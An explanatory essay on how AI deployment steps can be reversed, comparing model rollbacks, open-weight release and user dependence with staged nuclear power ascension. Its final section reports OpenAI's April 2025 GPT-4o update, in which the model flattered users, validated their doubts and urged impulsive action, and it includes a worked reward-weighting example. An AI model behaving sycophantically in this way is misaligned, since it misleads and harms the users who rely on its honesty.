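# Reversing AI deployment steps: model rollbacks, open-weight release and user dependence

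## What it means to reverse a deployment step

AI companies usually deploy models in stages. They release a new model to a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. They may start with a chatbot that can only answer questions, then let it edit files or send email. Sometimes a company that has run a model only on its own computers later lets anyone download it. Other industries also work in stages. Nuclear plant operators, for example, raise a reactor's power in steps (power ascension) and test the plant at each level before going higher.

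Deploying an AI model in stages is safer than deploying it all at once, partly because each stage gives information before the next one begins. The rest of the safety depends on the assumption that someone can return to the previous stage if one turns out badly. If nobody can, the last increase is as permanent as it would have been in a single step. How much of a deployment the developer can reverse depends on where the model runs, what changed, and what people did with it in the meantime. It also depends on which of at least four meanings of "reversible" is used, since a deployment can be reversible in some senses but not others.

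### Where the model runs

A current AI model is a network of many simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers against examples, and puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as files that cost very little to copy, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

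With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the provider controls. A user sends a question over the network through a website or an app, and the provider's machines run the model and send back the answer. Other companies can build products on a hosted model by having their own software send requests through an interface called an API. Neither the users nor these companies receive the weights. If the provider swaps one version for another, the next question from every user goes to the new version, whether or not the user has noticed.

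The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the model's files. People can then run the model on their own or rented machines and retrain it for their own purposes, without needing the developer's servers or permission.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, says a host can monitor how people use the model, limit how often they use it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions intermediate arrangements, such as releasing a model only to researchers or to people who pass some check. These reduce the number of copies outside the developer's control but do little to restore control over a copy that has already been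 released.

### Four kinds of deployment step

A deployment step is any change that widens what an AI model does in the world. There are four main kinds:

- a new version, which replaces or joins the one that people already use;
- more users, as when a model moves from a trial group to the general public;
- more permissions, so that the model may do things it could not do before, or users may do more with it;
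- release of the weights.

One launch can combine several of these, and a step can look too small to count as one. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests a customer may send per hour. Customers had been trying to build automated agents on the model, but the agents kept stalling a few minutes into each hour. Under the new limit the agents work, adoption grows quickly, and some people use them for harmful purposes, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The company can restore the old limit because it hosts the model.

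Permissions determine whether a model only produces text or also changes things outside itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents a register of 536 software tools that AI agents can call on and rates each by how hard its effects are to undo. About 62 percent fell in the lowest class, which covers actions such as reading a file. Of the other 203, 115 fell in the highest class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These draft ratings are shaky. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 cases the review settled, 75 matched the register and 67 received a higher class. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen the result and who would carry out the repair. An agent's permissions can therefore be easy to withdraw even when the effects of an action it has already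 taken are hard to undo, and two careful people may disagree about which actions have such effects.

### Holds, rollbacks, suspensions and retirements

A hold stops a deployment step before it happens. A developer with a new version ready, or a plan to admit more users, waits until somebody has reviewed the evidence and agreed to go ahead. The delay may lose the developer some business, but there is nothing to repair afterward. The other three actions are taken after a step has happened.

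A rollback replaces the deployed version of a model with an earlier one, so users still have a working model. A suspension cuts off access to a model temporarily, whether or not another model is available in its place. A retirement is a planned, lasting end to access. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided against holding back an update to GPT‑4o, then rolled it back days later.

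A developer may be able to reverse even a model's retirement if it has kept the weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classes the company's models as active, legacy (no more updates), deprecated (still working, with a named replacement and a future retirement date) or retired. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before retirement, after which their requests fail. However, Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

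European law uses different terms. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, "withdrawal" means a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from being supplied on the market. In everyday speech, withdrawing a model means ending access that people already have. The Act calls that a "recall", which it defines as a measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a measure can count as a recall even if it fails. Neither definition covers what the system did before the measure was taken.

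### Four senses of "reversible"

Someone who calls a deployment step reversible may mean any of the following:

- Restorable software: the provider can put the earlier version back into service.
- Revocable access: the provider, or an authority, can stop people from using the model.
- Undoable effects: someone can put right what the model caused while it was in use.
- Affordable reversal: whoever makes the decision is still free to choose to go back, at a cost that is bearable.

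Restoring an earlier version of a hosted model takes more than a copy of its old weights. The model also depends on written instructions, stored memories of past conversations, connections to other programs and rules for routing requests to machines. If the new version has changed how memories are stored, the old one may not be able to read them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers save all these parts together and test the rollback procedure in advance.

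Being able to revoke access to a new model version is different from being able to restore the old one, and a developer can have either ability without the other. A provider that kept no working copy of its old version can shut off the new one but has nothing to replace it with. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to stop people from running the new version, even though the old one is still available to anyone who wants it.

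Bergen, writing about the disposal of radioactive waste, sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible: a society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and to undo its undesirable outcomes. The second condition is harder to meet, because a technology's effects may remain after its use stops. In AI deployment, the residual effects of a step are whatever it caused that remains after the developer reverses it.

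Waghmare and Sufi set a strict test for whether a single action by an AI agent can be exactly reversed. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible must have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Few actions that affect other people meet these conditions. Deleting a public message, for example, does not remove it from the memory of those who read it. Even with a private file, if a colleague has added a page since the agent's edit, restoring the saved copy deletes that page. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring the whole saved copy brought back the original text but destroyed the later work. Where exact restoration fails, the alternative is compensation, such as a refund, a correction or an apology, which may be adequate but leaves the world in a different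 state from the one before the step.

Affordable reversal belongs on the list because nearly everything would count as reversible if expense were a separate question. A company could then call a deployment reversible just because it was able to switch the model off, whatever the expense. Nuclear waste raises the same problem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) observes that a future society could in principle dig up waste even from a sealed repository, given enough resolve, money and technology. Knowing this doesn't help much in planning a repository, so the agency ties reversibility to effort and says planners should keep enough flexibility to change an earlier decision "without excessive effort".

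The word "reasonable" is open to abuse, because a company that doesn't want to withdraw a profitable model can always call the cost of doing so excessive. The Nuclear Energy Agency's partial answer is to agree on the criteria beforehand. At its hold points, the decision-maker considers whether to go back as well as whether to go on, and records the result. This makes it harder to invent a cost limit after bad news arrives. It doesn't settle whose costs count, and in AI deployment the provider, its customers and the people the model harms may well disagree about that.

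Going back also tends to get harder over time. Bergen draws on the economic theory of lock-in, in which a series of small commitments, each hard to undo, reinforce one another until switching to an alternative becomes impractical. These commitments can be buildings and equipment, or rules, habits and shared assumptions. For AI models, the most important is dependence, meaning the loss that a person or organisation would suffer if a model they have come to rely on were changed or withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues give dependence as a reason why restricting a model may be difficult in practice, even for a developer that controls all access to it.

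### An example: the tutoring chatbot

A hypothetical company hosts a mathematics tutor for 300 schools. Version 1 gives hints. In September the company moves every school to version 2, which gives a full solution to any pupil who asks. Homework marks rise and the pupils are delighted. In January teachers report that many pupils cannot do the problems on paper, and the company concludes that version 2 was a mistake.

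The company can restore version 1 by the evening, because it saved that version with its instructions and settings and tested the procedure for returning to it. Every question passes through the company's own computers, so it can also cut off access to the tutor entirely, which is even faster than restoring version 1.

Reinstalling version 1 does not give pupils back the term they spent reading solutions when they could have been practising. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems and let roughly half of them, chosen at random, use an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, those who had lost the assistant solved 71 percent of the last three problems on average,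 against 77 percent for those who never had it. People who said they had mainly asked for answers averaged 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints 76 percent, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the type of use may not explain the gap. The experiment shows that taking the assistant away does not return people to where they would have been without it, at least not straight away. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how a whole term would turn out or how quickly pupils would recover. The company could pay for extra lessons, which might help a good deal, but they would compensate pupils for the lost practice rather than undo the loss.

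Fully suspending the chatbot would also now do too much harm. During the autumn the schools dismissed their homework tutors and planned the spring around the chatbot, and examinations are six weeks away. The company can still switch it off, but that would leave thousands of pupils with no help at all when they most need it. Going back to version 1 would do less harm, but teachers would have to rewrite their lessons, and pupils used to getting solutions would get only hints just before the examinations.

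Suppose instead that the company had begun with ten schools for four weeks, and that those schools had kept their human tutors. The software and its off switch would be the same, but far fewer pupils would have lost practice, each would have lost much less, and the schools could have gone back to their old arrangements straight away. Whether the effects can be undone and the reversal is affordable depends mostly on how large the step is, how long it lasts and what people give up in the meantime, and very little on the model itself.

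Suppose the company had also published version 2's weights in September. It could still put version 1 back on its own servers in January, but any school that had downloaded version 2 could keep using it.

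## How a nuclear plant reduces power after a failed test

The tutoring company decided to reverse its change only after teachers complained, four months after making it. Before raising a nuclear plant's power, staff write down which measurements would make them stop or lower it again, and who must agree before they continue. They also test the equipment they would use to lower the power. Even so, a reactor that returns to a lower power is in a different state from before the increase, because running it has produced radioactive material that keeps giving off heat.

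### Raising power in stages

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each split uranium atom split other atoms. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine that drives a generator. Operators can lower the power by sliding control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core, where the fuel sits. Inserting all the rods at once, known as a trip or scram, stops the chain reaction within seconds.

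The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. Its *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory Guide 1.68, 2013) describes how a new plant can get from an empty reactor to full power. The guide is advice, and a company may use another method if it can show that it still meets the regulations. The 2013 version was still the latest in February 2026, according to *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, the NRC's list of such guides. In a 2023 review, NRC staff found no problems with the guide's technical content but decided to merge it with related guides and update it to match newer international standards. They planned to publish a draft by mid-2024.

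Testing starts before the reactor is fuelled. After loading the fuel, staff time how fast the control rods go in before they start the chain reaction. They run the first nuclear tests at less than 5 percent of full power, then raise power in steps, with major tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The guide recommends at least three hold points for these reactors, at about 25, 50 and 75 percent. At each one, designated people evaluate the results and decide whether power can go higher.

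The results have to meet acceptance criteria that the company wrote into each test procedure beforehand, with an allowance for measurement error. Passing the tests at one power level may not be enough, because a plant can be within all its limits at 25 percent and still show a trend that would take it over one of them at 50. The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980) instructs the agency's inspectors at the 25 percent stage to check that the company has resolved every anomaly, extrapolated its results and compared them with predictions.

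Just before each power increase, operators reset one of the automatic trips. The guide says to set it no more than 20 percent above the next power level, so that a serious overshoot shuts the reactor down without anyone having to decide.

The guide also recommends that companies order their tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. For example, a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and in a pressurised-water reactor the auxiliary feedwater system helps provide it. The NRC recommends testing this system before the plant exceeds 25 percent power. Another test cuts off the plant's own generator and its outside electricity supply together, at 10 to 20 percent power. At that level the core produces much less heat than at full power, so staff have more time to deal with anything that goes wrong. The rule can't cover everything, since some tests require full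 power, such as one that suddenly disconnects the generator.

After a failed test, staff may keep the reactor at its current power while they make a repair and repeat the test, or they may explain in writing why the unexpected result is acceptable. The guide calls for reducing power when vibration measurements suggest that pipes or parts inside the reactor could reach their structural limits. The company then has to show that they are strong enough before it raises power again.

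### The Susquehanna uprate

Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, faced this vibration problem when its owner, PPL, sought an uprate, which is an increase in a reactor's licensed maximum power. The reactors had been running since the 1980s. According to the NRC, PPL asked to go from 3,489 to 3,952 megawatts of heat, an increase of about 13 percent. A plant's heat output is roughly three times its electrical output. The NRC approved the uprate in January 2008.

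Both units are boiling-water reactors, in which water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. A large metal structure near the top, called the steam dryer, removes droplets from the steam before it goes to the turbine. Steam flows faster at higher power and can make the pipes and the dryer vibrate, much as blowing across the top of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. If the dryer cracks, pieces can break off and travel down the steam pipes. This concern came from experience. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006) refers to a 2002 notice about a dryer cover plate that failed after a recent uprate.

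Metal that bends back and forth millions of times can crack at a stress far below the one that would break it in a single pull, so PPL's two limits for the dryer were for alternating stress, the kind that vibration causes. Level 1, which the dryer was not allowed to exceed, was 13,600 pounds per square inch. Level 2 was 11,000 and gave an earlier warning.

Stress on a dryer inside a working reactor is hard to measure directly, so PPL put strain gauges, which detect tiny amounts of stretching, on the main steam pipes. For each frequency of vibration, engineers had calculated how strong the signal from the pipes could be before the stress on the dryer might reach each limit. This gave them a Level 1 curve and a Level 2 curve to compare the readings with.

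Rausch (2011), in *Extended Power Uprate Master Test Procedure*, set out how Unit 2 would cover the last part of the increase. PPL had already taken the reactor to 3,733 megawatts in 2009. The next step, to 3,855 megawatts, went as follows:

1. Two review committees and the plant manager approve the results at 3,733 megawatts, and staff lift a formal hold that forbids going higher.
2. Operators raise power by no more than 1 percent an hour, while a test team records vibrations along the way. They leave the control rods where they are and pump more water through the core. The extra flow sweeps out steam bubbles, and with more liquid water around the fuel the chain reaction speeds up.
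3. At 3,855 megawatts, operators keep the power within a band 18 megawatts wide. Engineers make two three-minute recordings from the strain gauges, and staff inspect the plant, using remote equipment for the areas they can't enter.
4. Engineers compare the recordings with the Level 1 and Level 2 curves and write an evaluation of the dryer.
5. PPL sends the evaluation to the NRC's project manager for the plant and notes the time at which the manager confirms receiving it.
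6. PPL waits at least 96 hours from that time. If its own committees and plant manager also approve, it can then start toward 3,952 megawatts.

The steps were much smaller than those of a new plant. The licence set each one at about 3.5 percent of the old maximum, or 122 megawatts, whereas a step of 25 percent at the new full power would have been 988 megawatts. A new plant's first stages take it through a range where its designers expect large margins. Susquehanna was going above any power it had run at before, toward a limit that engineers could only estimate. Each increase could take as little as about three hours, and the wait afterward took at least four days.

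PPL didn't need the NRC's approval to continue after each step, only confirmation that the evaluation had arrived. If the agency raised no objection within 96 hours, the company could go on. This prevents a slow regulator from holding up a plant indefinitely, but an overworked official could let a step through by not reading the evaluation in time.

The licence also required PPL to reduce power if the test failed. If the signal from the strain gauges went above the Level 1 curve at any frequency, PPL had to return the reactor to a power at which it no longer did so. Operators could do this with the same pumps they had used to raise power. Before raising power again, PPL had to resolve the discrepancy, document that the dryer was still sound, and send this to the NRC. If other sensors showed certain vibrations growing as power rose, a less serious warning, PPL had to stop raising power and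 report to the NRC, but didn't have to reduce it.

The condition didn't specify how far to reduce power, so if the signal crossed the curve at 3,840 megawatts and fell back below it at 3,800, 3,800 was low enough. An AI company that replaces one version of a model with another usually has no intermediate level like this, although it can gradually reduce the number of users or the model's permissions.

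The requirement to reduce power applied only to Level 1, but engineers had to confirm that the results were within both levels. If a test wasn't successful, they had to write an exception report, and somebody had to decide what to do about it before the next power increase.

PPL needed the NRC's prior approval to loosen the Level 1 criteria, the size of the steps or the method behind the stress limits, so it couldn't relax a limit on its own after failing a test. But if the signals came close to a curve, the licence required PPL to re-evaluate the load on the dryer and set new criteria from the new data. That is reasonable, since the curves were estimates that measurements could improve, but it also gives the company a way to turn a failure into a pass. One safeguard was that PPL had to submit its method for updating the curve before the uprate began, when it didn't yet know whether an update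 would loosen or tighten the criteria.

PPL finished raising power in the summer of 2011. PPL Susquehanna's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station Replacement Steam Dryer Report* (2011), dated July 17, covers the stage at 3,855 megawatts. The NRC's *Susquehanna, Unit 2, Replacement Steam Dryer Report, Start-Up, 114% Power Test Plateau* (2011) lists an August 30 report on the final stage. The two reports are only about six weeks apart, so a long power reduction between them seems unlikely. Susquehanna is therefore a better example of how to plan a reduction than of how one goes in practice.

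### Testing the reduction itself

Plants also test large power reductions to check that the equipment works. One such test is a load rejection, in which the generator suddenly loses some or all of the demand for its electricity. The turbine then meets less resistance and starts to speed up. Valves cut the flow of steam to it within moments, but the reactor is still making steam at the old rate. The plant has to divert the excess, usually around the turbine to the condenser, while its control systems reduce the reactor's power to match the lower demand.

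Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee finished its power ascension with such a test in 2016. Larson reports in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* that the plant went through more than 40 tests, with pauses at 30, 50 and 75 percent power. Staff deliberately tripped both the reactor and the turbine. The last test was a 50 percent load rejection from full power, after which the unit safely returned to 100 percent. It then had to run at full power for at least 20 days before its owner could declare it in commercial operation.

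The plant also had to halt testing for about a month because a transformer in the yard that connects it to the grid caught fire on August 30. Larson writes that the fire did not affect the unit's own systems, which responded as designed.

For a full load rejection test, the NRC's typical criteria include keeping the reactor's pressure below the point at which the first safety valve opens, and having the safety systems work without help from the operators. A plant that reduced its power could still fail if an operator had to step in or a safety valve opened.

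These tests disturb a plant that is running normally. General Electric, which designed many boiling-water reactors, proposed skipping the largest tests for a common type of uprate. In 2003 the NRC approved the company's general approach to these uprates but said it would decide case by case whether a plant could skip the tests. A company can argue that a test is riskier than it is worth, but the NRC doesn't accept that argument alone. Its reviewers also have to consider that a test may reveal a hidden fault under controlled conditions.

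The NRC's position seems right. If a plant has never made a large power reduction, its first will probably come during a real fault, when other things are also going wrong. A plant that has only just shown it can run at full power also has the most to learn from a large reduction. The same reasoning supports practising a rollback of an AI model while the current version is working well.

### The heat that remains

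When an operator trips a reactor, the chain reaction stops almost at once but the core stays hot. Each uranium atom that split has left behind smaller atoms, usually two, called fission products. Most of these are radioactive and release heat as they decay, some within seconds and others over many years. Control rods can't stop this decay, so the plant has to keep removing the heat.

A simple formula, which goes back to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives the approximate decay heat:

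P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's operating power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The formula follows from a rule of thumb that the heat from a single fission falls with its age as roughly age^−1.2. The most recent fissions have an age of t and the oldest have an age of t + T. Adding up the heat from fissions of every age in that range gives the difference in the brackets.

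A reactor of Susquehanna's size, with a full power of 3,952 megawatts, still produces about 17.5 megawatts of heat one day after it shuts down if it had been running for a year. One day is 86,400 seconds, and 86,400^−0.2 is about 0.103. The second term is about 0.0316. The difference, 0.0713, times 0.0622 is 0.0044, or 0.44 percent of full power. That is enough heat to boil away nearly 28 tonnes of water an hour if the water is already at boiling point. If the reactor had been running for only a week, the second term is about 0.068 and the reactor produces 8.6 megawatts.

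The same calculation for other times gives:

| Time since shutdown | After a week at full power | After a year at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 91 MW | 101 MW |
| 1 hour | 31 MW | 40 MW |
| 1 day | 8.6 MW | 17.5 MW |
| 30 days | 0.5 MW | 5.2 MW |

These are estimates. The constant in the formula varies between versions, and using 0.066 instead of 0.0622 would raise every figure by about 6 percent. The figures for a week's run also assume that all the fuel was new. Susquehanna had been operating for decades, and a refuelling replaces only part of the core, so the older fuel would have added heat from earlier runs.

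In the first minute after shutdown, the decay heat depends little on how long the plant ran, because most of it comes from fission products that form and decay quickly. A plant that has run for only a week therefore needs emergency cooling nearly as powerful as one that has run for a year. A month after shutdown, the year-long run leaves about ten times as much heat as the week-long run, because it has built up far more of the fission products that decay slowly. At any time after shutdown, the heat is also proportional to the power level during the run, so a week at 25 percent power would leave only about 2 megawatts after a day.

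This helps explain some advice in Regulatory Guide 1.68. The NRC notes that a company can more easily fix design or construction problems found during power ascension if it has kept the reactor's output, and so its stock of fission products, to a minimum. Less radioactive material means less heat to remove during a repair and generally less radiation for the workers. The guide tells companies to finish the tests promptly but in an orderly way, and says that taking too long may itself indicate poor operation or a basic design flaw. A company following this advice would stay at each power level long enough to get the test results, but wouldn't run the plant for months before looking for faults. Users' dependence on an AI model can build up over time much as fission products do in a reactor.

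Each power increase also makes a later shutdown somewhat more demanding. Susquehanna's uprate raised its power by 13 percent, which raised the decay heat at any given time after a long run by the same percentage. The NRC warns that the extra heat from an uprate can change the timing and order of the actions operators must take in an emergency. A shutdown procedure that worked at the old power may leave too little time at the new one, so staff have to check it again as part of the increase.

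### Xenon and wear

Reducing a reactor's power can also make it harder to raise the power again soon afterward. Iodine-135, a common fission product, decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. While the reactor is running, neutrons destroy much of the xenon as it forms. After a shutdown, the neutrons no longer do this, but the iodine keeps decaying into xenon, so the amount of xenon rises for about half a day before falling.

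With fairly fresh fuel, operators can often overcome the xenon by pulling the control rods further out. Near the end of the fuel's life, they may not be able to pull the rods out far enough and may have to wait a day or more to restart. Reducing power without shutting down has a similar but smaller effect. The effect goes away by itself within a few days, unlike most effects of running a reactor. The NRC recommends that pressurised-water plants test their ability to control these changes in xenon at 75 to 85 percent power, though a plant can rely on results from one of essentially the same design.

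Reducing power does not undo wear. If Susquehanna's dryer had vibrated too hard at 3,855 megawatts, returning to 3,733 would have stopped or slowed the damage, but any crack would have remained until someone repaired or replaced the part. Reducing power can also add wear. A trip from full power changes temperatures and pressures quickly, which strains the metal, and designers allow for only a limited number of such events over a plant's life.

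## How a hosted model is returned to an earlier version

A company that hosts an AI model can return to an earlier version by redirecting users' requests to it, using the same system that sends them to the new version. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described publicly, the companies usually spent longer finding the problem, or deciding what to do about it, than switching versions.

### Stored weights, spare machines and gradual switching

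A provider can store a complete copy of the old version cheaply, but running it is expensive. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, mentions that each of the company's models is too large for a single chip and runs across tens of chips or more. Chips running the new version can't serve the old one at the same time, so the provider needs spare machines or must offer worse service during the change.

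Suppose a provider runs its model on 1,000 groups of chips and has 50 groups spare. It loads the old version onto the spare groups, checks that they work, and sends them 5 percent of the traffic. That frees 50 groups running the new version, which it then reloads with the old one. The switch takes 20 rounds, or 20 hours if each takes an hour. With 200 spare groups, it would take five rounds. But idle chips are expensive, and providers may have few of them. When customers complained about its service in spring 2026, Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*) that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

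Switching gradually also lets engineers catch a problem with the old version before everyone has it, but it means some users get that version back sooner than others. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o in April 2025, it finished the rollback for free users first and then worked on paid subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). The gap can be much longer when other companies also sell access to the model, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's models. In September 2025, Anthropic deployed a fix for one fault on the 4th, finished rolling it out on its own service and Google's by the 16th, and was still working on Amazon's when it published its account.

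Some customers can roll back a model themselves. A business that uses a model through an API can usually pin a version, meaning its software requests that exact version by name and keeps getting it until the provider retires it. The business can then try a new version on a few tasks and return to the old one by editing a line of its settings. Pinning works only if the provider doesn't change the named version. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

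People who use a chatbot through an app have less control. When OpenAI released GPT‑5.2 in December 2025, it kept the two previous models available to paying users for three months, as BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* reported.

The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, is usually the fastest thing for a provider to change. It is text, so changing it doesn't require loading different weights onto thousands of chips. It can discourage a behaviour that the model learned in training, but the behaviour remains in the weights and may return when a conversation goes in an unexpected direction.

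### Do companies practise rollbacks?

Public evidence that AI companies test rollbacks before they need them, as nuclear plants do with large power reductions, comes mainly from a questionnaire by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. One question covers the emergency measures a company has in place. To tick the first box, a company must be able to return a deployed model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours, and must have successfully tested a full rollback in the past year. Another box is for a live emergency drill.

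In the July 2025 answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI ticked the box for rollback but not the one for a drill. OpenAI ticked neither box, but wrote that it could roll back models rapidly around the world and gave the GPT‑4o rollback as an example. By November, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also reported a live drill, according to an update from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

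The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the companies' latest answers. Z.ai selected every listed measure, OpenAI gave nearly the same written answer as before, and Anthropic referred readers to its policy documents. Google DeepMind and Meta returned the questionnaire, but the index prints no answer from either to this question. xAI was not among the five companies that responded.

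This evidence is thin. Z.ai and xAI reported their own tests without saying how long the tests took or what went wrong. OpenAI's example is more informative in that it was a real rollback that outsiders could observe, but it took about 24 hours, twice the time the questionnaire allows, and was more than a year old by the summer of 2026. Companies may well rehearse rollbacks without disclosing it.

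Ordinary launches give providers regular practice at switching versions, because a rollback uses most of the same machinery and the large companies launch something every few weeks. But a launch doesn't show whether last month's version can still read this month's stored memories, or whether someone with the authority to withdraw a popular product can be reached on a Sunday.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

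GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in a year. To make an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

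The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI used "sycophancy" to mean flattery and also validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

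A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below about 0.29. A change that raises w from zero to 0.2 keeps the honest answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.66, and so does a second change of the same size when tested alone. But if both changes are made to the same model, w rises to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes the model more flattering.

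Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. Four of the more than 40 current and former employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

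Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI said these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning before it launched the update.

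OpenAI's deployment process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The update therefore did not have to meet any standard for sycophancy, and the testers had only their impressions to weigh against good metrics. OpenAI relied on the metrics and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

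The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt.

Willison (2025) published both prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and try to match their "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the model's sycophancy, but the company later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was only a stopgap. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small interventions might help a little, but that fully dealing with sycophancy would take larger changes to how companies develop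 and train models.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March, known inside the company as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. A still earlier version might have flattered people less, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Hundreds of millions of people kept using the model until GPT‑5 replaced it as the default in August.

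This kind of compromise is hard to avoid when an update bundles several changes into one set of weights. OpenAI couldn't remove the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the finished model and keep the better coding. It could retrain, which takes time, or choose from the complete versions it had saved. A company that puts fewer changes in each update has more intermediate versions to return to.

### Time to reversal and exposure

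The time it takes to reverse a deployment step has three parts:

time to reversal = detection + decision + switching

Detection runs from when the step reaches users until the provider knows something is wrong. Decision runs from then until someone orders the reversal. The provider usually gives that order, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. Switching then lasts until the last user is off the faulty version.

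A long delay matters more when more people are using the model. A simple measure of exposure is user-days, the number of users affected multiplied by the number of days they are affected. If the number of users affected changes during that period, as it does in a gradual switch, the calculation can use the average.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is an upper bound on the number who had the update, since many of them don't use ChatGPT every day and some will have been using other models. OpenAI gave dates but few exact times, so the durations in the table below are rounded to whole days. The table also assumes that the rollout and the rollback each happened at a steady rate, so on average half of the users had the update on those days.

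| Period | Length | Average users affected | Exposure, in user-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, April 24–25 | 1 day | 250 million | 250 million |
| Detection after full rollout, April 25–27 | 2 days | 500 million | 1,000 million |
| Decision, April 27–28 | 1 day | 500 million | 500 million |
| Switching, April 28–29 | 1 day | 250 million | 250 million |
| Total | 5 days | | 2,000 million |

If OpenAI had given the update to 1 percent of users and everything else had taken just as long, the total would have been 20 million user-days instead of 2 billion.

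Based on the table's figures, if OpenAI had been able to switch everyone back instantly on Monday, exposure would have fallen by 250 million user-days, or an eighth. Detecting the fault a day earlier would have reduced it by twice as much. The improvements OpenAI announced afterward fit this, since they concern tests, human judgement and communication rather than a faster switch.

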